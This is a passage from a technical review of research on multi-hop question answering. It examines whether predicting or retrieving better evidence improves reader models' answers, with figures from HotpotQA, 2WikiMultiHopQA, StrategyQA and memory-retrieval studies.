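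Adding an unrelated sentence reduced exact match by 13.4% of its original value for the answers-only reader and by 8.9% for the three-task reader, to scores of roughly 62.4 and 67.1. The advantage from evidence training was therefore about 4.7 points on the altered text, compared with 1.6 on the original. The three-task reader also lost less than the answers-only reader on each of the other three altered versions, and the reader trained on answers and triples lost the least.

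This is some of the best evidence that evidence labels change how a reader finds its answers. It also means that an ordinary test can understate the benefit, since a reader can still answer correctly there by taking the shortcut. The results were mixed on HotpotQA-small, where the three-task reader's score fell more than the answers-only reader's on one altered version (5.1% against 3.0%) and less on another (1.3% against 4.0%). Ho and colleagues suggest that the position shortcut was too weak in that dataset to matter much.

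#### Different questions about the same text

The result was different when they changed the questions. For 2Wiki, they reversed the comparison questions, so "Who was born first?" became "Who was born later?". They replaced each of the other questions with a question about one of the steps needed to answer it. For example, a question about someone's grandfather might become a question about that person's father. The new questions should be no harder than the originals for a reader that follows the intended reasoning.

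All four readers did far worse, and evidence training made the drop larger. The answers-only reader's exact match fell from 72.0 to 37.1, and the three-task reader's from 73.6 to 34.2. Of 134 altered HotpotQA questions checked by crowd workers, the answers-only reader got 50 right and the three-task reader 42. On a larger, automatically generated set of 659, their exact match was almost the same (40.4 against 40.5).

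The results on the altered 2Wiki questions also show how closely the reader's correct answers were associated with correct triples. Ho and colleagues reported how many of the 12,576 altered questions the reader answered correctly, how many it produced correct triples for, and how many it got right on both. The remaining counts can be found by subtraction.

| Trained to predict | Answers right when triples were right | Answers right when triples were wrong |
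|---|---|---|
| Answers and triples | 2,249 of 6,851 (32.8%) | 1,860 of 5,725 (32.5%) |
| All three | 2,420 of 6,450 (37.5%) | 1,880 of 6,126 (30.7%) |

The reader trained on answers and triples was barely more likely to answer correctly when it got the triples right. It got both right on 2,249 questions, compared with about 2,238 expected if the two were independent. This is surprising because the triple often contains the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is "Who is the father of Charles of Valois?" and the triple is (Charles of Valois, father, Philip III of France). The same network could output that triple and still give a different name as its answer.

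Ho and colleagues report that correct triples contribute to finding the correct answer in 37.5% of cases for the three-task reader. That probably overstates the contribution, since the same reader was right 30.7% of the time without correct triples. Some of the 6.8 percentage point difference may arise because both the triples and the answer are easier to get right on easier questions.

They offer three possible reasons for the weak connection. First, the reader learns triples by classifying pairs of entities, which is very different from answering a question in words. Second, the triples for comparison questions leave out the last step. For example, they give two dates of birth but not which is earlier. Third, the model does not use the order in which the triples link up. They suggest teaching the intermediate steps as questions instead, so that the evidence task has the same form as the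 answer task.

### Answering only from the selected facts

If the answer layers don't use the list of evidence, a developer can make them depend on it, as Schuff and colleagues did with Select & Forget. The model makes two encodings of the text, one for selecting evidence and one for answering. After selecting facts, it sets the answering encoding of every other fact to zero.

As the earlier table of scores showed, evidence prediction improved slightly, but answers became clearly worse. Answer F1 fell by almost four points, while joint exact match rose a little.

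The likely reason is that the existing model could still answer correctly after failing to select a relevant fact, because its answer layers could read that fact anyway. Both models selected about 85% of a question's annotated facts on average, but Select & Forget removed the facts it did not select. Schuff and colleagues had checked earlier models by hand and found that they used facts missing from their explanations. In the existing model, 11.6% of answers lay outside the selected facts, compared with 1.5% in Select & Forget.

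The published scores fit this explanation. Applying the earlier formulas for p1 and p0 gives these rates.

| | Existing model | Select & Forget |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence exactly right | 39.8% | 42.2% |
| Answer right, given exactly right evidence | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer right, given any other evidence | 45.2% | 40.3% |

Accuracy fell by 2 points on questions where the evidence was exactly right and by almost 5 on the rest. The second drop accounts for about 2.8 of the 3.4 points lost in answer exact match. Joint exact match counts only questions with perfect evidence, so it leaves out most of this loss, and it rose because the increase in such questions outweighed the 2-point drop. That smaller drop may come from giving each task its own encoding, which removes some of the sharing that is supposed to make multi-task training work. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that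 of deleting text.

Making a reader model's answer depend more closely on the evidence it predicts can lower accuracy, because errors in the evidence then lead to errors in the answer. A user who wants to check the answer may still prefer a model that uses only the sentences it shows.

Schuff and colleagues also tried a gentler method. They kept the existing design and added a training penalty whose size depends on the combination of answer and explanation, with no penalty when both match the annotations. The model then selected many more facts. Evidence recall rose from 85.3% to 93.3%, but precision fell from 78.0% to 66.8%, and evidence F1 dropped by almost 4 points. This is probably because the penalty depends on the probabilities of the annotated facts and doesn't account for extra ones. Answer F1 barely changed (63.8 to 63.6), as is also the case with many improvements in evidence scores.

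### Gains in one score only

Smaller mismatches are easy to find in designs less extreme than Select & Forget. In *Locate Then Ask*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) built a reader that works through a question in steps. It finds the sentences for the first step, and a separate model turns them into a simple question. Another model answers that question, and the reader uses the question and answer in the next step. Wang and colleagues compared this with an ordinary one-step reader, using three pretrained models as the base. These are the changes in exact match on HotpotQA.

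| Pretrained model | Answer | Evidence | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.80 → 60.52 | 57.16 → 59.00 | 38.67 → 40.31 |
| ELECTRA | 69.49 → 70.11 | 62.80 → 64.27 | 46.75 → 48.55 |
| ALBERT | 70.14 → 70.73 | 62.78 → 64.17 | 46.60 → 48.54 |

Evidence scores rose by 1.4 to 1.8 points in all three cases. Answer scores rose by about 0.6 points in two cases and fell by 0.3 in the third, which had the largest evidence gain. The joint score rose by more than 1.6 points in every case, so someone who looked only at that score would think the method worked equally well in all three.

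Answer accuracy can also improve with little change in evidence prediction. *Answering while Summarizing* (Nishida et al., 2019) trained a reader to choose evidence sentences one at a time, taking earlier choices into account. It achieved the best evidence score on HotpotQA at the time, with an evidence F1 of 84.7 and an answer F1 of 68.7. Select, Answer and Explain, a slightly later system built on BERT, scored 85.3 on evidence and 74.8 on answers. The comparison is loose because the systems differ in many ways, but the answer score rose by six points while the evidence score barely changed. The simplest explanation is that the later system used a better pretrained model.

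### Choosing evidence after the answer, or before it

The order in which a system predicts its answer and its evidence limits how one can influence the other. *A Simple Yet Strong Pipeline for HotpotQA* (Groeneveld, Khot and colleagues, 2020) describes Quark, a system that picks its evidence last. One model scores every sentence for relevance to the question. A second reads as many of the top-scoring sentences as fit into its input and chooses an answer. A third then scores all the sentences again, using both the question and the chosen answer, and the system presents the best set as its evidence.

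The final step can improve evidence prediction but cannot change the answer. Including the answer raised evidence F1 from 85.35 to 86.97, while answer F1 stayed at 81.21.

Even so, Quark's evidence and answers tend to be right together. Groeneveld and colleagues report that the evidence was exactly right for 65.9% of questions with a right answer and 50.9% of those with a wrong one. Quark's published scores imply that it answered about 73% of questions correctly when its final evidence was exactly right and about 60% otherwise. A right answer helps the last model find the right sentences, and both outputs depend on the text the first model selects, so this 13-point gap does not measure how much good evidence improves answers.

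Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction*, used the opposite order, putting the evidence before the answer. They extended FiD, an existing model that reads the question with each passage separately and then writes an answer. Their version, PathFid, writes the title of the first article, markers for its relevant sentences, the same for the second article, and finally the answer. It generates this text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it, so the evidence can influence the answer.

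One example question is about the 2010 population of the place where the Memphis Hustle basketball team is based. FiD answered 12,430, the population of Lakeland, a Memphis suburb. PathFid first listed the article on the team and then the one on Southaven, the suburb where the team plays, and correctly answered 48,982.

On the full HotpotQA development set, PathFid raised answer exact match from 64.4 to 65.8. On IIRC, another dataset with questions that draw on several articles, it raised the score from 63.4 to 65.2. These gains are about as large as those from an ordinary evidence loss, even though PathFid's design gives the answer direct access to the evidence. An extended version, PathFid+, reached 72.7 on HotpotQA, but it also reads passages in pairs, so the improvement can't all be attributed to evidence prediction.

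Learning to predict answers also seems to help readers predict evidence. When Yavuz and colleagues trained PathFid to write only the two article titles, it got both right for 71.6% of questions. When they trained it to write the answer after the titles, this rose to 71.8%. The answer can't have guided the titles as the model wrote, because it comes after them, so any real effect must have come through training. However, the 0.2-point difference may be noise.

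Yavuz and colleagues also found that PathFid's answers were generally more accurate when its evidence F1 was higher. Accuracy was much lower when none of the evidence was right, especially for questions in which one article leads to the next. They take this as indirect support for the view that the model bases its answers on the evidence it has written.

We would expect this pattern if that were true, and it counts against the idea that PathFid's evidence is unrelated to its answers. But it can't show whether the answers depend on the evidence or the reverse. Quark's evidence and answer scores also rise together, even though it produces its answers first. Differences in question difficulty could produce the same pattern even if PathFid didn't use the evidence it wrote, because it still has access to all the passages when it writes the answer. In about one in ten responses, PathFid's answer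 did not appear in the sentences it had just listed. Yavuz and colleagues call the method a step in the right direction rather than a complete solution. A stronger test would be to replace PathFid's evidence with different sentences before it writes the answer, and see whether the answer changes.

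## Giving the answering model better or worse evidence

Training a model to predict evidence changes the model as well as the evidence it predicts. A more direct test varies the text supplied with the same questions, so that their difficulty can't affect the result.

A full test needs four versions of the input, according to Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*.

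| Text supplied with the question | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| None | What the model can recall from training or guess |
| Only the annotated evidence | How well it answers when it doesn't have to look for the evidence |
| A long text that includes the evidence | Whether it can also find the evidence |
| Passages chosen by a search step | Whether the search delivers enough |

Xia uses the first two scores as reference points. If S is the score with a realistic input, then

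share of the possible gain achieved = (S − S_none) / (S_annotated − S_none).

Suppose two systems both score 0.60 with retrieved passages and 0.70 with the annotated evidence, but with no evidence the first scores 0.10 and the second 0.50. The retrieved passages give the first system 0.50 of a possible gain of 0.60, or 83%, and the second 0.10 of a possible 0.20, or 50%. This ratio is meaningless if the annotated evidence doesn't raise the score, which can happen when the model can already answer the questions without it. Most of the studies below leave out at least one of the four versions, which limits what we can conclude from them.

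### Adding the connecting passage

In the earlier HotpotQA question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer, the article on the band is the connecting passage, which identifies the singer, and the article on Thom Yorke is the answer passage. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, measured how much the connecting passage adds to answer F1. They trained and tested readers with the answer passage alone and then with both passages, leaving out questions that compare two things.

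| Reader | Answer passage only | Both, connecting passage first | Both, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA baseline | 70.00 | 70.75 | 69.80 |
| BERT | 77.86 | 79.15 | 75.27 |
| HotpotQA baseline with co-matching | 70.23 | 74.26 | – |
| BERT with co-matching | – | 80.77 | – |

The complete evidence raised F1 by only 0.75 points for the baseline and 1.29 for BERT. When the two passages were in random order, both models did worse than with one passage, even though the text contained everything an annotator thought necessary.

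Either the questions didn't require the connecting passage, or the readers couldn't use it. To find out which, Wang and colleagues added co-matching, in which the reader compares the answer passage with the question and with the connecting passage, then combines the two comparisons. With co-matching and both passages, the baseline reader scored 4.3 points higher than it had with the answer passage alone and no co-matching, and BERT scored 2.9 points higher. The extra layers can't explain the baseline's gain, because F1 stayed at about 70 when the researchers gave the same co-matching reader two copies of the answer passage. The connecting passage therefore contained useful information, most of which the ordinary readers hadn't used.

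Still, the baseline reached an F1 of 70 without the connecting passage. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset. If a question asks for a sports team and the passage mentions only one, the answering model doesn't have to work out which team the question means. The connecting passage is also more useful in practice than this experiment suggests, because a real system often needs it to find the answer passage. Here the researchers had already found that passage.

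### Raising recall from 20% to 100%

Liang and colleagues varied the evidence over a much wider range. They gave UnifiedQA, a pretrained question-answering model, four paragraphs for each StrategyQA question and six for each HotpotQA question. At full recall, these included all the annotated paragraphs. At lower levels, they replaced some annotated paragraphs at random with distractors, paragraphs that a search step had ranked highly but annotators had not marked. They trained the model separately for each recall level on 1,855 questions from each type and repeated each experiment nine times.

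| Questions | Score at recall 0.2 | Score at recall 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, yes or no | 63% accuracy | 66% accuracy |
| HotpotQA, yes or no | 70.9% accuracy | 79.8% accuracy |
| HotpotQA, answer copied from the text | about 0.3 F1 | about 0.7 F1 |

A fivefold increase in recall more than doubled the score on the HotpotQA questions whose answers the model had to copy from the text. On StrategyQA it added three points, or about seven of the 229 test questions, which was within the normal variation between runs.

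The answer format explains part of this. A model that guesses between yes and no will be right about half the time, while a name or a date is much harder to guess, so evidence has less room to improve accuracy on yes-or-no questions. But accuracy on HotpotQA's yes-or-no questions still rose by almost nine points, so something else must also be limiting the gain on StrategyQA.

Liang and colleagues compared accuracy across questions grouped by how much evidence the reader had for each one. The HotpotQA reader was much more accurate on questions for which it had all the annotated paragraphs than on the rest. The StrategyQA reader was about equally accurate whether it had all of them or only some.

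Liang and colleagues then took the questions with complete evidence and changed the input at test time. Both readers did worse with no paragraphs, so both were using the text in some way. When only the distractors were left, the HotpotQA reader's accuracy fell, but the StrategyQA reader did almost as well as before. It relied on the distractors about as much as on the annotated evidence, and the researchers could not explain why. A paragraph on roughly the right subject may help the model recall something from training, or it may contain a useful fact that the annotators didn't mark.

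The questions are answerable. People who could search Wikipedia got 87% of a sample right, with an average of only 1.24 searches per question. But a reader given the annotated paragraphs often still has to do most of the reasoning. One question asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The evidence mentions their children in scattered places, so the reader must find and count them, then assume that the man with more children probably has more living descendants. Another question depends on how many commas there are in a billion. The paragraph gives the number as 1,000,000,000, and the reader has to count the commas.

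Expanding the training set to about 5,500 examples made little difference. The best StrategyQA result, 72.5%, came from giving the reader every annotator's paragraphs and no distractors. For such questions, Liang and colleagues recommend improving how readers answer from the annotated paragraphs before improving the search.

Current language models can count commas and supply everyday assumptions far better than this reader, so they may gain more from complete evidence on StrategyQA. They have also learned many more of the answers in training, which would make the gain smaller. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is larger.

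### Evidence lost before it reaches the reader

Better search helps only if the answering model receives the text it retrieves. Systems often retrieve more text than they pass on, and use a packing step to select what to keep. Retrieval recall is usually measured before this step.

*Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) examined the loss when the packed text was limited to only 160 tokens, or roughly 120 words. It used 7,739 HotpotQA cases, each a question paired with a packing method, in which the search had found all the annotated documents. In 27% of them, the packed text no longer contained the exact wording of the reference answer. A minority of these texts still contained the answer in other words, so packing removed the answer in slightly fewer than 27% of cases. Mean answer F1 was 0.61 when the exact wording survived and 0.20 when it did not.

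Differences in difficulty could explain part of that gap, but Bala also changed the packing while keeping the questions fixed. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one packing method included 5.4 points more of the annotated documents than another. The answer string appeared in the packed text about as often (0.7 points less), and F1 was 0.8 points lower, which could easily be due to chance. The additional text was mostly connecting evidence, which had also added little for the ordinary readers in the 2019 experiment.

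The other change shortened the text by deleting individual words with the program LLMLingua-2. Compared with Bala's packing method, this removed the answer in another 24% of cases, and F1 dropped from 0.451 to 0.326.

Developers rarely face a 160-token limit now, so losses this large should be unusual. But a larger reader doesn't remove the problem. Bala tested readers from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and at every size the method scored 4.4 to 6.6 F1 points higher than simply keeping the highest-ranked text.

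In Xia's synthetic tests, five open-weight models used the same evidence less well inside a long input than on its own. On questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, however, they did better with the full text than with the passages a search step had selected. A developer therefore has to weigh the evidence a search leaves out against the evidence a model overlooks in a long text.

Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko traced these losses for their 108 multi-hop questions about chat histories. With their new search method, the reader received all the evidence for only 38 questions. For 45, the search never found all of it. For the other 25, the system found all the evidence but then discarded some of it, for three questions while scoring the candidates and for 22 while cutting them down to the final ten messages.

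The replay mentioned earlier kept the same reader and changed only the messages it received. The new method delivered 124 of the 327 annotated messages, compared with 114 for the old one. A language model acting as judge marked 32 answers fully correct, down from 35, and accepted 35 refusals to answer, up from 31. Answer F1 fell from 0.191 to 0.183. All of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, as we would expect when the evidence improved so little.

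In a second replay, Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko kept the new messages but replaced the reader's instruction to give the shortest possible answer with a version that allowed one brief reason backed by the messages. Fully correct answers rose from 32 to 36, but accepted refusals fell from 35 to 24, so the acceptance rate dropped from 62.0% to 55.6% (95% confidence interval for the change, −13.1 to −0.9 points). Changing the instruction changed the answer score more than improving the search had.

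### Could the answer score have detected a change?

Many systems turn passages and questions into vectors and look for the passages closest to the question. An exact search is slow, so developers use faster methods that miss some of these passages. *ANN Search* (Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis, 2026) found that answer quality stayed almost level while the share of the ten closest passages that the search returned fell from 100% to 40%. The paper calls this share "recall", but it doesn't measure whether any of the ten contain the annotated evidence.

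Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis lowered this recall artificially. At the lowest setting, four of the ten closest passages remained and the next-closest ones replaced the other six. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 200 HotpotQA questions at each setting. The scores moved very little over the whole range:

| Measure of the answers | Lowest to highest score on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| BERTScore (0 to 1) | 0.75–0.76 |
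| Similarity of the whole answer to the reference (1 is identical in meaning) | 0.52–0.55 |
| Grade from a language model (out of 10) | 9.13–9.19 |

The study's main argument is that developers spend too much computing time finding the closest passages when slightly more distant ones are good enough. The results are consistent with that. A passage ranked eleventh may be nearly as relevant as one ranked tenth, and if the most useful passages were among the four that stayed, the answering model lost little.

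They are much weaker support for the claim that answers don't depend on evidence. BERTScore compares the words of two texts using vectors that represent their meaning in context, so it can give substantial credit to a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong Seattle band. We would need to know how far the score falls when the evidence is useless, but the study didn't test the questions with no passages or with unrelated ones. The drop from 0.76 to 0.75 would be half of what the passages contributed if the score without them were 0.74, but trivial if it were 0.40.

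The grades have a similar problem. An average above 9 out of 10 seems high for a small model answering multi-hop questions after a single search, especially when its answers are only moderately similar to the references. A lenient judge would make it hard to detect a gain or a loss. Exact match would have been a better metric for HotpotQA, or at least a useful addition.

### Gains where evidence had been missing

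Evidence looks far more valuable in *BioMem* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory systems for biomedical language models. These systems store earlier records and retrieve some of them when a new question arrives. The researchers asked 1,505 questions about biomedical facts. Across four retrieval systems, accuracy was 77% to 88% when at least one retrieved record had the same answer as the new question, and 12% to 16% when none did.

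They also tested 325 questions about long medical conversations. One system, A-MEM, answered 5% of questions fully correctly when it retrieved none of the annotated memories, 57% when it retrieved some and 89% when it retrieved them all.

These comparisons are between different questions, and Li and colleagues say that the conversation results do not establish a causal effect. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference, particularly as many of the answers are specific biomedical facts that a model can't easily guess. The difference is smaller when the same questions are compared. When the model received the whole conversation instead of A-MEM's selection, it got 55 questions right that it had previously got wrong and 22 wrong that it had got right, a net gain of 33 questions, or about 10 percentage points.

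#### Searching again for missing facts

Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, searched for more evidence only where it seemed to be missing. Their main dataset was MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps to answer. GPT-4.1-mini broke each question into steps and retrieved three passages per step. A small classifier then flagged any step whose passages appeared to lack the necessary fact, and the system searched again for that step with a rephrased query.

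The second search raised overall accuracy from 51.9% to 55.6%. Accuracy rose 17.0 points on questions with four flagged steps and 0.4 points on questions with none. The 17.0-point gain comes from only 47 questions, where correct answers rose from about 4 to 12. If the 0.4-point gain refers to the system that searches again only at flagged steps, those questions received no new passages, and the gain reflects variation between runs, not extra evidence.

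The results by type of failure are stronger. Where the annotated passage had been missing, adding passages raised accuracy by 8.6 points, while retrieving 20 candidates and using a second model to choose the best three raised it by 25.3 points. Where the search had already found the annotated passage but the passage lacked the fact, accuracy fell by 0.5 points. Mo and colleagues found that in almost all of these cases the document collection didn't contain the fact, so another search couldn't supply it.

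How common such cases are depends on how they are counted. Mo and colleagues found 1,749, or 47% of the steps that lacked a fact, when they counted the passages accumulated over several steps. When they matched each step to its own annotated passage, they found 598, or about 18%. By the second count, a better search could fix considerably more of the failures than by the first.

Retrieving more text sometimes lowered accuracy. On three-step questions, searching again at every step reduced it by 2.1 points, while searching again only at flagged steps raised it by 2.1 points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the system searched again at more than half of the steps, but accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 78.9%. Mo and colleagues suggest that the first search was usually enough because the questions concern well-known people and things that Wikipedia covers thoroughly. GPT-4.1-mini may also have learned many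 of the answers in training. A run with no passages would have helped to separate these explanations.

#### The same questions, with and without complete evidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, compared two ways of using the same store of memories from long conversations. NEMORI, an existing system, retrieved all the annotated evidence for 68.8% of questions, while their own system, QEMem, did so for 92.8%. With Claude Opus 4.5 writing the answers, accuracy was 80.7% using NEMORI and 91.4% using QEMem.

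They then grouped the questions by how much evidence NEMORI had found, and compared the two systems within each group.

| Evidence found by NEMORI | Change in accuracy with QEMem |
|---|---|
| All of it | about the same |
| Part of it | +24.2 points |
| None of it | +40.0 points |

The questions with partial or no evidence were 31.2% of the total and produced 98.2% of the net gain. Both systems answered the same questions, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the BioMem figures. Its own, smaller weakness is that accuracy was already about 93% where the evidence was complete, so no method could have gained much there.

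Besides retrieving memories, QEMem rewrites them as short structured claims with quotations from the source, checks whether they are enough to answer the question, and searches again if they aren't. When Opus 4.5 answered directly from the results of the first search, with the same limit on the final text, its accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the full system. Li and colleagues' 10.7-point improvement therefore comes from both better retrieval and better presentation of what the search found.

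### Evidence for a wrong answer

An answering model that follows its evidence closely will also follow wrong evidence. In the biomedical questions above, about a fifth to a quarter of all responses from the retrieval systems were wrong answers that matched the answer in another retrieved record. These matches don't show that the record caused the mistake, because the model might have made the same mistake without it.

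In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of worse evidence on 15 systems. They first asked each system a set of questions without any documents and kept the ones it answered correctly. Then they supplied a passage with one statement changed to support a particular wrong answer. In one example, the correct answer is *Tomb Raider* and the edited passage supports *Uncharted*.

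They used two instructions for the system. The strict one was to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The soft one allowed the system to rely on its prior knowledge when that conflicted with the documents. The table gives averages for TriviaQA-RC, one of the three main datasets, with the edited statement at the beginning, middle or end of the passage.

| Systems | Switched to the planted answer, strict | Switched, soft | Accuracy with the unedited passage, strict | Accuracy, soft |
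|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial or API models | 21.9% | 9.8% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Four open models of 7–9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 37.6% | 83.2% | 83.3% |

The strict instruction made every group 10 to 13 points more likely to abandon a correct answer, and it brought almost no improvement when the passages were accurate. A separate check on 500 questions with two small models gave a similar result: the instruction made them abandon correct answers more often, by 14.0 points in one model and 9.7 in the other, with no clear increase in the number of wrong answers that accurate passages corrected.

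Each system's switching rate covers only the questions it had answered correctly on its own, so the groups are not strictly comparable. The search agents may have higher rates because of their training or size, or because the other models had easier questions. The comparison between instructions is more reliable because each system's questions stay the same.

In the *Uncharted* example, a system that adopts the planted answer and cites the edited passage would pass a check that compares the answer with its source, because the passage supports the answer. Zhou and colleagues' results mean that making a model depend more on its evidence helps only to the extent that the evidence is more reliable than the answer the model would have given without it.

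### When better evidence raises accuracy

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because evidence can fail to change an answer at several points. A rough calculation based on an extension of the earlier accuracy formula illustrates this. Suppose a new search method finds complete evidence for 20 more questions in every 100. If packing removes the answer in 27% of these cases, as it did in Bala's HotpotQA test, the reader receives useful text for about 15 of them. If the reader would answer 20% of those correctly without the new evidence and 60% with it, accuracy rises by about 6 points.

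With yes-or-no questions, the last two rates might be 63% and 66%, as they were at the two ends of the StrategyQA experiment. The same improvement in search would then add less than half a percentage point. It would add almost nothing if the old search had already found the evidence, as it usually had in QEMem's largest group of questions.

Better evidence therefore improves accuracy when it is correct, was previously missing, and reaches the answering model, and when the model can work out the answer from it but could not have guessed or recalled that answer otherwise. HotpotQA questions with answers copied from the text met these conditions in Liang and colleagues' experiment, and the score more than doubled. With StrategyQA, previously missing evidence also reached the model, but the model couldn't do much with the paragraphs and could guess between two answers.

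A developer can check most of this before building a better search by running the model once with no evidence and once with only the annotated evidence. The difference between the two scores shows how much better evidence could improve accuracy. If the difference is small, a better search will probably help little, and the next step is to find out whether the model already answers correctly without evidence or can't use the evidence it receives.

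## Answers and evidence found without connecting the facts

A model can get both the answer and the evidence right without combining the facts it lists. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* with a question that asks which country gained independence when the Cold War began. One sentence in the text dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. The model is meant to take the year from the first sentence and use it to find the second.

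A model can find the answer and its evidence without connecting the facts. If only one sentence mentions the Cold War and only one gives a date for a country's independence, the model can pick out each sentence by its topic and answer "India". It would give the same answer if the text dated the Cold War to 1960. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning because the model never uses one supporting fact to select or interpret another.

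### Splitting the evidence in two

To measure how much of a score a model could get this way, they run it on incomplete texts. For a question with two supporting facts, the test works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the text and remove a different supporting fact from each.
2. Run the model on each copy separately.
3. Combine the outputs without any further reasoning. For the answer, keep the one to which the model gave the higher score. For the evidence, take every fact it selected in either run.
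4. Check whether the combined output is still right.

With invented confidence scores, the Cold War question might go like this:

| Text | Answer | Evidence selected |
|---|---|---|
| Without the Cold War sentence | India (0.8) | India's independence |
| Without the India sentence | Korea (0.3) | Start of the Cold War |
| Combined | India | Both sentences |

The combined output is perfect even though the model never received the two sentences together. Three supporting facts can be divided into two groups in three ways, and four facts in seven. The test tries every division and keeps the best result, because a model might connect two facts but find the third separately.

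Trivedi and colleagues compare a model's ordinary score on each question with its score on the split text. They count the lower of the two as obtainable by disconnected reasoning and attribute the rest of the ordinary score to combining facts. On HotpotQA, they treated the two annotated paragraphs as the supporting facts and tested XLNet, a pretrained language model from 2019. Its answer F1 was 71.9, of which only 17.5 points came from combining facts. An older and much simpler baseline scored only 60.2 in total but gained about as many points from combining facts.

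XLNet's joint F1 for answers and supporting paragraphs was 14 points higher than the baseline's. Only 3 of those points came from combining facts across paragraphs, even though a joint score is meant to be harder to raise by luck.

Models can also get high evidence scores without connecting the facts. XLNet trained on the split texts reached an F1 of 91.2 on supporting paragraphs and 75.7 on supporting sentences. With normal training and the complete text, its sentence F1 was 83.9.

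The test for disconnected reasoning was also checked on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't connect facts from two paragraphs. It correctly attributed nearly all of that model's score to disconnected reasoning. The result is less certain for an ordinary model, because the test only shows which questions the model can answer from incomplete texts. The model may still combine the facts when it has both.

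### Why one paragraph is often enough

Earlier experiments had shown that many HotpotQA questions don't require both paragraphs. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) discusses a question that asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. One paragraph says the reserve protects bonobos, and another says people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. Only one of the ten paragraphs supplied is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without the paragraph about the reserve.

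One BERT model reads each paragraph alone, proposes an answer, and estimates how likely it is that the paragraph contains no answer. It then uses the answer from the paragraph most likely to contain one. It reached an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system listed alongside it. Given only five words of each question, starting with the question word, it still scored 52.1.

Min and colleagues examined 100 questions in which one article leads to another and sorted them by what a reader needs:

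| What the question requires | Share |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the others offer no rival answer of the right type | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is enough to identify the answer | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8% |
| Unclear, because the annotated answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

People can use these shortcuts too. On 200 such questions, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.1 without the connecting paragraph. People can connect two facts, yet by a subtraction similar to the one in the split test, they gained only about 5 points from the connecting paragraph. XLNet's 17.5 points therefore partly reflect how few questions in the dataset require connecting facts. The comparison is rough because the split test also includes a run without the answer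 paragraph.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence separately. For 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, it picked a sentence that contained the answer, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks for the head office of the hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of. The sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi" shares so many words with the question that a model can find it without connecting the family to the company. Finding a sentence that contains the answer is easier than answering the question, since the sentence may contain several possible answers.

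For WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset, Chen and Durrett built a model that used only the question and the answer options, without the supporting documents. It got 59.7% right, while the best of three published systems they compared it with got 64.8%.

These shortcuts are weaker when a system has to search all of Wikipedia, where many paragraphs are about animals. The single-paragraph model of Min and colleagues scored only 38.4 F1 with ten retrieved paragraphs and 39.1 with 500. Adding the two annotated paragraphs to the 500 raised its score by 14 points, to 53.1, even though the model cannot connect paragraphs. A gain in accuracy from better search may therefore only mean that the system found the paragraph with the answer.

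### Asking about each step

Another approach is to ask a model the intermediate questions. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer … Sub-Questions?* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) split 1,000 HotpotQA questions into two steps each and checked the results by hand. One question asks what year Guns N' Roses performed a promotional song for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. A model correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film that was, it said *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

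Across three models, 49.8% to 60.4% of the correctly answered questions had at least one step that the model got wrong when asked about it separately. Exact-match scoring somewhat overstates this problem. When Tang and colleagues also accepted close matches, their counts implied a range of 38% to 49%.

The published counts also show how closely success on each step goes with success on the full question. These are the percentages of full questions answered correctly, by exact match:

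| Model | First step right | First step wrong | Second step right | Second step wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 59.9 | 55.9 | 83.0 | 33.9 |
| DecompRC | 64.1 | 61.7 | 88.7 | 29.4 |
| CogQA | 55.5 | 50.0 | 82.4 | 18.9 |

Knowing the film made the models only 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to get the year right. We would expect a much larger difference if they usually identified the film first. The second step matters far more, which is less surprising because it has the same answer as the full question.

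A failed step doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut on that question, because the models had trained on longer questions and may have handled the shorter ones badly as a result. In 3% to 5% of cases, a model answered both steps correctly but still got the full question wrong.

### Making shortcuts less useful

Harder distractors only partly solve this problem. Min and colleagues replaced the eight irrelevant paragraphs with ones that their single-paragraph model rated as likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after they retrained it on similar distractors, even though it still could not connect paragraphs. Ho and colleagues' altered paragraphs, discussed earlier, disrupted a different shortcut, based on the answer's position.

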